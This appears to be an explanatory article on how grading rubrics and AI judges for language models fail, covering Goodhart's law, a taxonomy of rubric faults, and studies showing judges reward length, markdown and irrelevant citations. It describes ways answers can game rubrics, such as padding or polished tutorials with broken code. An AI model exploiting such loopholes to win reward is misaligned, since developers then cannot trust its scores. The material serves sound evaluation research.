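# Faulty grading criteria in language model evaluation: marks for style, and valid answers marked wrong

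## What is a grading rubric, and what does it mean for one to fail by Goodhart's law?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Teachers use rubrics for essays and lab reports, which have no single right answer to compare with. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. In the last few years, rubrics have also been used to grade language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers want to know how well a model handles medical, legal or programming questions, but they have far too many answers for people to read. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 medical questions. They had a model write sixteen answers to each question it trained on, and another language model graded them. One pass through a set that size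 produces about 320,000 answers.

Grading starts from the prompt, meaning the question or instruction that the model received. Someone (often a language model) writes a rubric for that prompt, and gives each criterion a weight for how much it matters. A second model, the judge, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The rubric score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

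R = (sum of the weights of the met criteria) / (sum of all the weights)

Dividing by the total puts long and short rubrics on the same scale, from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues used this formula with 7 to 20 criteria per question, and weights of 1.0 for an "Essential" criterion, 0.7 for an "Important" one and 0.3 for an "Optional" one. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), applies it to AI agents that research practical, everyday questions. Its overall score is a plain average of the task scores, so every task counts equally, however long its rubric.

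Many criteria are presence criteria, which give marks for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while absence criteria give marks for leaving something out, such as a false claim or padding. Gunjal and colleagues phrase absence criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them a weight of 0.9. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes another convention, in which an undesirable feature has a negative weight and the answer earns the absolute value of that weight when the judge does not find the feature. Both conventions give the same marks, and under either one an empty answer gets full marks on every absence criterion.

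Gunjal and colleagues point out that hidden tests for code and answer keys for mathematics each amount to a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, which is whether the program passes the tests or the final number matches the key. The main alternative to a rubric is overall judgement, where the judge rates the whole answer, or picks the better of two, without a list of criteria.

Rubric scores are used to compare models and to train them. For comparison, *PRBench* (2025), for instance, supplies expert-written criteria for grading models on legal and financial work. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure shifts the model towards the kind of answer that received higher rewards. In rubric-based training, the reward is the rubric score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided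 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explain that this is appealing because a list of criteria shows why an answer did well, which a single number doesn't, and developers can edit the list.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for Python code that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the code should return 3, 1, 2. A grader scores two answers using a rubric with four criteria, worth ten points in total.

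| Criterion | Points | `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` and nothing else | `list(set(xs))` with a docstring and a heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the right output | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses a set | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Includes a docstring | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| States the running time under a heading | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Rubric score** | **10** | **3/10** | **7/10** |

The bare answer is correct. A Python dictionary cannot hold the same key twice, and it keeps keys in the order they were first added. A set also drops duplicates but does not preserve order, so the second answer can return 1, 2, 3. The second answer has a docstring (a short description inside the code) and a note on running time, and it scores 7 while the correct answer scores 3.

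The rubric is less silly than this makes it look. Its author probably had a standard solution in mind, which is to loop through the list, keep a set of the items already seen, and copy each item only the first time it appears. That code is correct, and with a docstring and a heading it scores 10/10, so a model that reached the top score would write correct code with some clutter around it. The author's mistake was to require this particular method. As a result, the wrong answer, `list(set(xs))`, and another correct one, `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, get the same score when they are presented the same way. Both score 3/10 without the docstring and heading, and 7/10 with them.

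There are two kinds of error here. False credit means giving marks for something that does not improve the answer or is not in it. The three points for using a set are false credit when the set has scrambled the list. So are the four points for the docstring and heading if the user only wanted working code. False rejection means withholding marks from a good answer. The one-line dictionary answer loses three points for not using a set, which it did not need, and four more for leaving out a docstring and heading that the user never mentioned.

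The judge can also cause either error by misreading a sensible criterion, for example by accepting an ordinary comment as a docstring. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges differ from the majority vote of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, agreed with the majority on 75.8% of its decisions, gave credit that the majority refused on 19.8%, and refused credit that the majority gave on 4.4%. GPT-5 agreed on 93.0%. The stronger models can also be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement more than error, but GPT-4o-mini clearly leaned towards leniency. A better judge would not fix the duplicate-removal rubric, though, because every mark in the table already follows the criteria exactly.

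People who write rubrics know that criteria can reward style and reject valid answers. *MatrixReward* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended writing, uses a language model to draft its rubrics and instructs it to write criteria that fit alternative valid answers and avoid "rewarding verbosity by itself". Objective criteria help two graders agree on whether an answer has a feature, but they don't ensure that the feature deserves marks. *PRBench* credits self-contained, objective criteria with "style-neutrality", but "includes a docstring" is self-contained and about as objective as a criterion can be, and it still rewards style.

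### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, central banks tried to steer their economies by setting targets for monetary quantities that had a stable statistical relationship with the outcomes they cared about. The relationships then broke down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart, a Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Goodhart's law, as he put it, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He called this a "humorous, throwaway line" in a recollection reprinted in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). McIntyre (2000), citing an encyclopaedia entry on the law, explains that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset, so if one kind of money is restricted,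 they will come up with another.

The best-known wording of the law comes from a later paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). In it, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, restated the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about examinations, where the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that grade separates one student from another.

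In a rubric, the measure is a criterion or the score. It is a proxy for the target quality, such as whether the answer is correct and useful. A Goodhart failure happens when the proxy stops tracking the target quality once somebody selects answers, or trains a model, to score well on it.

This definition leaves out many bad criteria. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the law to a metric that can improve a system until people push it so far that "further optimization is ineffective or harmful". The metric must therefore have worked at some point. The criterion "Uses a set" never did, because it lowers the mark of a correct answer and raises the mark of a wrong one the first time anyone applies it, before any model has had a chance to adapt. Trying the rubric on two or three answers is enough to reveal the error.

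The docstring criterion could be different. Suppose programmers who write docstrings also tend to test their code. Then, among answers by people who have never seen the rubric, a docstring is a fair sign of correct code, and the criterion would do well in a trial on those answers. But once docstrings are rewarded, soon every answer has one, including the wrong answers, because adding one takes a few seconds and doesn't change what the code does. The docstring then no longer helps to identify correct code. The pool of answers has changed while the criterion has stayed the same, and the stronger the selection for high marks, the further that pool can drift from the one on which the criterion looked sound.

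The two faults call for different checks. A rubric's author can catch a criterion that was wrong from the start before using the rubric, but has to keep looking for a Goodhart failure, because the evidence does not exist until models have adapted. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the risk in training "is not static", and that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the model learns from it. The same rubric can have both faults, and rewarding models for meeting a criterion that was wrong from the start will also spread its error.

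Using rubrics to compare models creates this pressure too, even when they are not used in training. A developer who tries ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has selected on that score without using it as a reward. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks the rulers of AI "in both senses of the word": they measure models, and they can also dominate what the whole field does.

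### Two threats to validity

Designers of school and aptitude tests worked on a closely related problem long before language models existed. They call what a test should measure the construct. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, set out the modern theory of test validity in a handbook chapter, *Validity* (1989). *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two major threats to validity.

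The first is leaving out part of what the test should measure, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies rubrics for legal work, notes that an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". The rubric in the duplicate-removal example gives two points to any answer that states a running time under a heading, but has no criterion for whether that time is correct. Even a flawless judge would have to give both points to an answer with the wrong running time.

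The second threat is measuring something irrelevant, or "construct-irrelevant variance". Messick divides it into irrelevant difficulty, which lowers scores, and irrelevant easiness, which raises them. A history test written in difficult prose gives weak readers scores that are too low for what they know, while a reading test can be too easy for pupils who already know the passage well. Both problems have close parallels in rubrics. The criterion "uses a set" is an irrelevant difficulty for the dictionary answer and produces a false rejection. Marks for the docstring and the heading are a form of irrelevant easiness that gives the wrong answer false credit. An omission works differently, since it leaves a fault unpenalized and need not award marks for anything.

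Messick calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the subject in a test of broader mathematical ability. Similarly, a docstring is clutter to someone who wants a line to paste into a script, but it may well deserve two points out of ten for a team that will maintain the code for years. Inspecting the criterion alone can't settle whether it is relevant, which fits Messick's view that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and not to the test as such. Evidence for a rubric in one use therefore does not automatically carry over to another, and a rubric that ranks today's models fairly may still make a poor reward.

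*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers ask such questions. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screening to 522, and a manual check to 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it set out to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers, and what it concluded.

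Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but close to half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The scoring figures are the most relevant to false rejection. Exact matching, where an answer must agree with the key, appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used no other method. About a fifth required a particular output format, such as JSON, which can be difficult for some models to produce. A model can then lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format, a clear case of Messick's irrelevant difficulty. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries. They also show how people can use a sound benchmark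 to support an unsound claim. They consider GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems, generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but doubt its use as a measure of logical reasoning.

The review counts what papers did and reported, so it doesn't estimate how many answers got the wrong mark. For the 46 papers that two experts read, agreement between the experts was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks it covers used a language model as a judge even in part, so it describes grading by answer key much better than grading by rubric.

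## What mistakes do rubrics contain, and can they be found by reading the rubric?

An author who rereads the duplicate-removal rubric with a second solution in mind will notice, without grading any answers, that "Uses a set" rules out correct code. If most faults were this visible, proofreading would catch them with far less work than collecting and grading answers. To study how much proofreading can catch, researchers at Snorkel AI, which builds data for training and testing AI models, listed the ways rubrics go wrong in the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). They then tested whether people, language models and statistics could detect each fault.

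*RIFT*, by Qi, Dickens and colleagues (April 2026), lists eight kinds of fault. A later version of the list, in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, by Aich, Qi and colleagues (October 2026), has nine.

To build the first version of their list of rubric faults, Qi and colleagues sampled 85 rubrics from five datasets. Experts had written or curated the rubrics in two of the datasets, and language models had written the rest. Three experts examined each rubric, which gave 255 annotations. They began by writing free comments on 25 rubrics. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, sorted the comments into a draft list, the experts corrected it, and the team repeated this with new rubrics until they found no new kinds of fault. The team had instructed GPT-5.2 to aim for seven to ten categories and to merge categories when in doubt, so the length of the list is partly a design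 decision. Qi and colleagues don't regard the list as exhaustive.

### Nine kinds of fault

Five of the nine are fairly plain problems of wording or coverage. The table gives the team's own examples, slightly shortened.

| Fault | What is wrong | A rubric with the fault | A rubric without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The verdict depends on a word like "clear", with nothing to pin it down | Summarize a study: 10 points if the summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" | Decline a meeting by email: 2 points for declining and proposing another time, 2 for a greeting and sign-off, 1 for avoiding insults |
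| Ungrounded verification | The grader has to check a fact but has no answer key or procedure | Add up 30 invoices: 10 points if "totals are correct" | Extract email addresses: 1 point for each address on a supplied list |
| Non-atomic criteria | One item bundles several requirements, with no partial credit | Summarize an article: 10 points for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | Answer with two reasons: 2 points for the answer, 1 for each reason, 1 for staying within 150 words |
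| Missing criteria | The prompt contains a requirement that no criterion covers | Write a 200-word email with a subject line: points for tone and grammar only | Return only JSON with a name and an age: points for valid JSON, the right keys, the right types and no commentary |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria reward the same thing | Essay: 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and being "easy to understand" | Research summary: separate points for supported claims, organization and stated limitations |

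Redundant criteria can change which answer scores higher. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about longer hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. Related criteria are not always redundant, though. An answer has to be valid JSON before it can have the required keys, but the two checks measure different things.

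A rigid criterion has a sensible aim but accepts only one way of meeting it. It requires a particular tool, method, structure or degree of precision that the prompt doesn't ask for, even though other choices would work as well. The team's example of a rubric that avoids this is for Python code that reads a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). It gives points for correct parsing and for handling commas inside quotation marks, but leaves the programmer free to use the pandas library or Python's built-in csv module. Rigid criteria, such as "Uses a set", lead to false rejection. A strict criterion is fine when the strictness comes from the prompt. For example, if the user asked for exact JSON keys, the rubric can require them.

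A misaligned criterion measures the wrong thing. In the team's example, the prompt asks for a haiku about winter, but the rubric gives five points for at least five academic citations and five more for a reference list in APA format. A good haiku gets no points and a bad one with the citations and reference list gets ten, so the rubric causes both false rejection and false credit. In less absurd, real cases, the rubric's author may assume a jurisdiction or an audience that the user never mentioned, or deduct marks for a sensible caveat.

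A rubric is hackable if a poor answer could easily get full marks. For example, one rubric for a recommendation request gives five points for at least ten pros and five for at least ten cons, so twenty irrelevant or repeated bullet points would get full marks. A minimum count does no harm when another requirement guards against padding. A rubric for five study tips passes because each tip must differ from the others and include a concrete example of how to apply it. The duplicate-removal rubric narrowly passes too, because an answer without the right output can get seven of the ten points but not all ten.

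Of the faults listed, hackability is most closely related to Goodhart's law, but a reader can spot the loophole in a rubric before any model has exploited it.

The ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, is giving criteria the wrong number of points, which can happen even when every criterion is sound. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris. Another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher if all the criteria carry equal weight.

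In the same paper, better weights for the criteria made only a small difference. On RubricBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be preferred, scores with equal weights picked the preferred answer 77.1% of the time. The best weights, which a model produced by comparing the criteria two at a time, raised this to 79.5%. Gains across six benchmarks ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, and may be slightly overstated because the researchers tuned two settings separately for each benchmark. Most of the wrong verdicts remained, so their causes lay in the criteria, the judge or the preference labels rather than the weights.

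### How common are the faults?

Qi and colleagues also compared human-written rubrics with synthetic ones, which are written by language models. In the April version, the single label "misaligned or rigid" applied to 63.2% of the human-written rubrics and 20.0% of the synthetic ones. "Hackable" applied to none of the human-written rubrics and 13.3% of the synthetic ones. The team interprets this to mean that experts write sharper criteria that can be too narrow or off target, while models write criteria that are broad but imprecise.

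These percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with 12 of 19 human-written rubrics and 6 of 30 synthetic ones being "misaligned or rigid", and with 0 of 19 and 4 of 30 being "hackable". The difference in misaligned or rigid rubrics is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference in hackable ones could easily be due to chance. If four hackable rubrics were distributed at random among the 49, there would be about a one in eight chance that none were human-written.

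Length may also explain the first gap. A rubric gets the label if even one criterion deserves it. Rubrics in ResearchRubrics, one of the two human-written datasets, average 1,059 words, compared with 68 to 145 in the other four datasets. A rubric ten times as long has many more chances to contain one criterion that is too strict. The 63.2% is a share of rubrics, so the share of faulty criteria could be far lower. The label also combined two faults, so we can't tell how many of the 12 rubrics would have rejected valid answers and how many graded the wrong thing.

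Vagueness was much more common than either. Of 48 rubrics in the test set, 35 had subjective language, 22 had non-atomic criteria, 21 had ungrounded criteria, 19 lacked a criterion they needed and 12 had redundant criteria. *C2* (2026), a paper on training models to write and use rubrics, also found vague rubrics. Its readers examined 80 rubrics by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without knowing whether that model or an improved version had written them. They found irrelevant criteria in 26.3%, and 33.8% relied entirely on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?"

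Chen and colleagues describe a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the accuracy of the verdicts by 27% on average. The 63.2% therefore does not show that models write better rubrics than people do. An expert's rubric may contain a criterion that is too strict and still rank most answers correctly.

### What readers notice and miss

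Experts who read the same rubric mostly saw the same faults. Qi and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of labels, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.64.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. On 50 rubrics, Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5.2's verdicts on hackability matched 92% of the time, yet their kappa, which corrects for chance, was zero. Almost all the verdicts were "no", so that much agreement was expected by chance. Scores can also mislead when faults are common. One automatic detector of subjective language had an F1 score of 0.854 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faults found). But 35 of the 48 rubrics had the fault, so flagging every rubric would have scored 0.843.

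A model reading a rubric can overlook how easily it could be gamed. In one coding example, the user wants to save contacts from a JSON file to a SQLite database. The rubric requires a structured explanation with step-by-step guidance and reasons for each step, but not working code. The experts labeled it hackable. The model identified the subjective wording and the missing criteria, but labeled the rubric not hackable because it had no "easily gameable numeric proxies" such as a minimum number of bullets. When the researchers then asked it to imagine someone trying to cheat, it described a long, tidy tutorial with subtly broken code and changed its label to hackable.

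Ungrounded verification is harder to notice because the criterion often reads well. Another rubric, for C# code, requires that the solution "avoids the deadlock issue" (a deadlock is when parts of a program wait for each other forever). The user clearly wants this, but the rubric gives no test case or expected behaviour, so the grader has to work out alone whether the code would hang. The model's critique covered the rubric's broad language but not how to check the main requirement.

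Human auditors can do better on this point if they see what the grader sees. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had two auditors per task read the task, the rubric and the evidence available to the grader, such as activity logs and finished files. They answered three questions: does the rubric match the ability the task should measure, does it cover the main conditions for success, and can the grader check each criterion with that evidence? *Claw-Eval* presents the results as support for its rubrics and reports that the remaining problems were mostly in borderline cases, such as where partial credit begins. Auditors can't answer the third question from the rubric's wording alone. None of the three directly asks whether a good answer that used a different approach would fail, so an auditor could approve "Uses a set" without thinking of the dictionary solution.

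### Turning the reading into numbers

Aich and colleagues wanted something more precise than a reader's label, so they computed measures from the text of the task and the rubric. The main one is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel votes on whether a criterion is essential to the task, and the ratio is

CVR = (number of "essential" votes − N/2) / (N/2)

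where N is the size of the panel. If four of five members vote "essential", the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. Five votes give 1, three give 0.2, and none give −1. The average over all the criteria is one measure of the rubric's quality.

The researchers count a criterion as core if its ratio is above zero, so three votes out of five are enough. Psychological and medical questionnaires usually require more agreement. In *Validation of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale among the Iranian adult population*, twelve experts voted and an item needed a ratio above 0.56, which takes ten votes. *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials* cites a rule that a panel of five or fewer must be unanimous on a related measure, the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. Small panels need strict rules because their members are more likely to agree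 by chance. If five people voted by tossing coins, a criterion would get three or more "essential" votes half the time, but all five only once in 32 tries.

A second measure compares the votes with the weights. The researchers rank the criteria by weight and by content validity ratio, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that more essential criteria always carry more points, and a negative value means that they tend to carry fewer.

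Suppose five panelists vote on which criteria in the duplicate-removal rubric are essential. The right output gets five votes, the docstring two, the running time one and using a set none. The rubric's weights are 3, 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. The rank correlation between votes and weights is zero, because the most and least essential criteria share the higher weight and the two in between share the lower one. If the weights were 1, 2, 3 and 4, it would be −1.

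A third measure is how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If correct output is the only core criterion in the duplicate-removal rubric, an answer that fails it loses three points of ten and keeps 0.7 of the score, as the wrong answer with the docstring and heading did. When several criteria are core, the researchers use the one with the least weight, since failing it loses the fewest points. The measure is hard to interpret for long rubrics. With twenty equally weighted core criteria, an answer that fails one keeps 0.95 of the score, even if the rubric's author made no mistake.

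The full set has 17 measures. Some come from sorting criteria by how central they are to the task or from rating them against a list of the task's objectives. Others are counts of criteria.

### Damaging rubrics on purpose

To test whether these measures respond to real faults, Aich and colleagues introduced faults into 60 expert-written rubrics, so they knew what the faults were. Half of the rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

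For most faults, a Claude Sonnet model rewrote the chosen criteria. To make a criterion rigid, the model was told to demand one exact phrasing, format or method where the task allowed many. To make one hackable, it was told to replace the requirement with a surface sign, such as a keyword or a section header. For the missing-criteria fault, a program deleted the chosen criteria. The team applied each of eight faults to half the criteria in all 60 rubrics, which produced 480 damaged variants. On 15 of the rubrics, they also damaged a quarter and three quarters of the criteria, which added 240 variants for a total of 720. They treated miscalibrated weighting separately because it changes only the points.

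GPT-5.5 supplied the panel votes and the other ratings for the originals and the variants. Making criteria hackable lowered the average content validity ratio the most, by 2.83 standard deviations. Making them rigid lowered it by 2.04, and making them misaligned lowered it by 1.85. The drops were similar when three models from Anthropic and Google voted instead, so they don't depend on using GPT-5.5. They were also larger when the criteria were damaged more.

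The measures barely detected ungrounded verification, and none moved by more than 0.32 standard deviations. The measure meant to capture irrelevant content, Messick's second threat to validity, did not respond reliably to any of the eight faults. Merging criteria even made rubrics seem more relevant, because a bundled criterion touches more of the task's objectives. Measures of rubric quality are proxies, so they are also subject to Goodhart's law. The researchers note that anyone scoring rubrics by the average relevance of their criteria could raise the score by bundling them.

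The team then trained a simple statistical classifier to name the fault from the changes in the 17 measures. Each test used a rubric whose variants were not in the training data. The classifier named the right fault for 75.0% of the 480 variants, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In most of its errors, it confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, or "misaligned" with "rigid". Treating each pair as a single fault raised the accuracy to 89.4%. With miscalibrated weighting added as a ninth option, accuracy was 72.0%.

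Claude Opus 4.8 did worse when the researchers simply showed it the task and the rubric and asked for the fault, answering correctly 56.7% of the time. It identified every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned were. It recognized none of the 60 ungrounded ones.

The 18-point gap is poor evidence that a set of measures beats a careful reading, because the comparison was uneven. The classifier was trained on hundreds of labelled cases and used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. The model was given one rubric without the original. Its test also included the 60 undamaged rubrics, and it could answer "none", which the classifier couldn't.

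A rubric's author, like the model, has no perfect original to compare with, so most of the evidence for some faults is missing. Deleting criteria mainly reduced their number, by 7.3 on average, and the remaining ones looked as sound as before. Someone who sees only the shortened rubric can't tell that it used to be longer. The researchers acknowledge that using the measures on new rubrics would require norms (typical values from a large collection), which they don't yet have.

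The model may also raise many false alarms. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so an author who relied on it would spend a lot of time investigating faults that might not exist. But some of these alarms may have been justified. The researchers assumed that the original rubrics were clean because experts had written them, yet the April version had found misaligned or rigid criteria in most of the human-written rubrics it sampled, though those came from other datasets. Grading real answers with the rubric could help separate true alarms from false ones, but it would cost more.

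### Weights that run backwards

The team could calculate a rank correlation between the weights and the panel's votes for 48 of the 60 original expert rubrics. The other 12 had no variation in the weights, the votes or both. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, so the criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. An answer to one of these tasks could fail the most essential criteria and still score well.

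GPT-5.5 cast all of these votes, which Aich and colleagues attribute to "an expert panel" in their abstract. For each task, it invented five suitable personas, each described in one line, and then voted in each role. For a paramedic's review of cardiac cases, the five were an emergency medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The weights came with rubrics that human experts had written, so the study found that a language model and a human expert disagreed about what matters in 10 of 48 cases.

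Using one model to play all five personas weakens the result considerably. The personas share the model's blind spots, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges. The votes do contain information, since they fell sharply in the damage experiment when the criteria got worse. But the backwards-weighting figure depends on deciding which of two reasonable requirements matters more to a cardiologist, which is much harder than recognizing that a keyword check is a poor substitute for a real requirement. The check with other models covered the average votes for three kinds of damage, and doesn't show whether human specialists would rank the criteria the same way.

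Even if the panel is right about what is essential, the author may have given a requirement few points because nearly every answer will meet it, so it does little to separate good answers from bad ones. That is defensible unless an answer fails the requirement and still keeps most of its score. The count of negative correlations is also sensitive to noise. Five votes allow only six ratios, so ties are common and a slightly negative correlation may mean very little. If authors had ignored importance, about half the correlations would have been negative, but only 21% were. Most of these experts therefore seem to have put their weights in roughly the right order, at least when importance is measured by the model's votes.

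A negative correlation is still easy to compute and gives a rubric's author a good reason to recheck the weights. To support the stronger claim that a fifth of expert rubrics are backwards, human specialists would have to vote on the same criteria. *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* has a suitable design, in which a human panel and a panel of simulated personas rate the same questionnaire items and the researchers count how often the two panels agree on which items are relevant. A similar study of rubrics could start with the ten that have negative correlations.

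## How does optional style come to earn marks?

Optional style can earn marks in three ways. A rubric's author may write a criterion that requires it, such as "Includes a docstring". The author may also use a count, such as the number of citations or tips, as a stand-in for substance. Finally, the judge may give higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers even when no criterion mentions either. The author can fix the first two problems by deleting the criterion or replacing the count, but the judge's bias carries over from one rubric to the next.

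### Criteria that require a style

Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese medical benchmark, includes 365 tasks based on real laboratory reports, in which the model has to interpret a patient's results. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and about a quarter of the criteria for these tasks require the answer to state a medical rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline, though the prompts don't ask for a source.

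*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models. On average, the models earned 16.5% of the points for stating a rule and its source, and 36.6% of the points for applying the rule to the patient. All ten did better at applying it. Using a rule correctly usually means knowing it, so many answers probably relied on the right rule without naming its source. Zhao and colleagues accept that a correct interpretation can lose the points for stating the rule and its source. They defend the criteria by arguing that a named source lets a clinician check the advice.

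### Counts that stand in for substance

In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared two answers from AI systems that search the web and voted for the better one. A statistical model of the votes gave a coefficient of 0.29 for citations that supported the claim they were attached to and 0.27 for irrelevant citations, so adding an irrelevant source helped an answer almost as much as adding a good one. These votes aren't rubric scores, but a criterion like "cites at least five sources" can also reward irrelevant citations, because it checks only how many there are.

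Extra citations don't impress all readers. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers voting on answers to scientific questions preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes, controlling for length and content. When an answer's lead in citations over its rival grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found in an experiment that people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, and that random citations lowered their trust. Padding a reference list seems to work best on readers who don't check it, including judges that only count citations.

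A whole rubric can also work like a count of the points an answer includes. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, even when the extra length makes them less useful. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same link during training, where longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but not more of those that require something to be absent. This can happen even with a flawless judge, because if a rubric lists twenty facts and the user needed five, an answer with all twenty gets the top score.

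Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length on scores by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 tasks from Med Evidence Bench. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model, and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 extra characters. OpenAI's figures for HealthBench imply a rise of 6.0 points per 1,000 characters, and 7.8 on its harder subset, HealthBench Hard. The 5.8 and 6.0 are close partly by coincidence, because Med Evidence Bench is in Chinese, where 1,000 characters hold far more content than in English.

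These slopes are an upper limit on false credit for length, because a model told to be detailed adds facts as well as words, and some of those facts deserve marks.

### Judges that favour length and formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether five models, acting as judges, favor markdown or length. Some pairs of answers had the same content, with one in plain prose and the other in markdown (simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points). Other pairs set an answer against a version about 2.8 times as long that added nothing of value. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The table shows how often each judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus how often it chose the other one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose the markdown or longer answer.

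| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. The judges also responded to content. When the shorter answer was cut off partway, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may have different preferences. The judges' disagreement over length suggests that a developer has to test the particular judge they use.

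Prompting a judge to avoid bias may not help much. Hou and colleagues used four open models to judge the *SciArena* pairs. Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers, but length had no significant effect on the researchers' votes. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias changed at most 3% of any judge's verdicts.

Soumik, and Hou and colleagues, both studied overall judgement, where the judge picks a winner. A rubric leaves less room for taste, especially if it includes a reference answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same models then graded all the answers against the official scoring standards, which included reference answers for most questions.

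Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Yet Sonnet and Luna had almost equal average scores, at 0.875 and 0.868, even though Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long. Lin's explanation is that an answer covering more of what the question requires is both longer and better, while a wordier style earns nothing. Because the comparison involves only two models, a small bonus for length could have hidden a small weakness in Sonnet's answers. A large bonus is less likely, since only a large weakness would cancel it out.

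### ChatGPT's goblins

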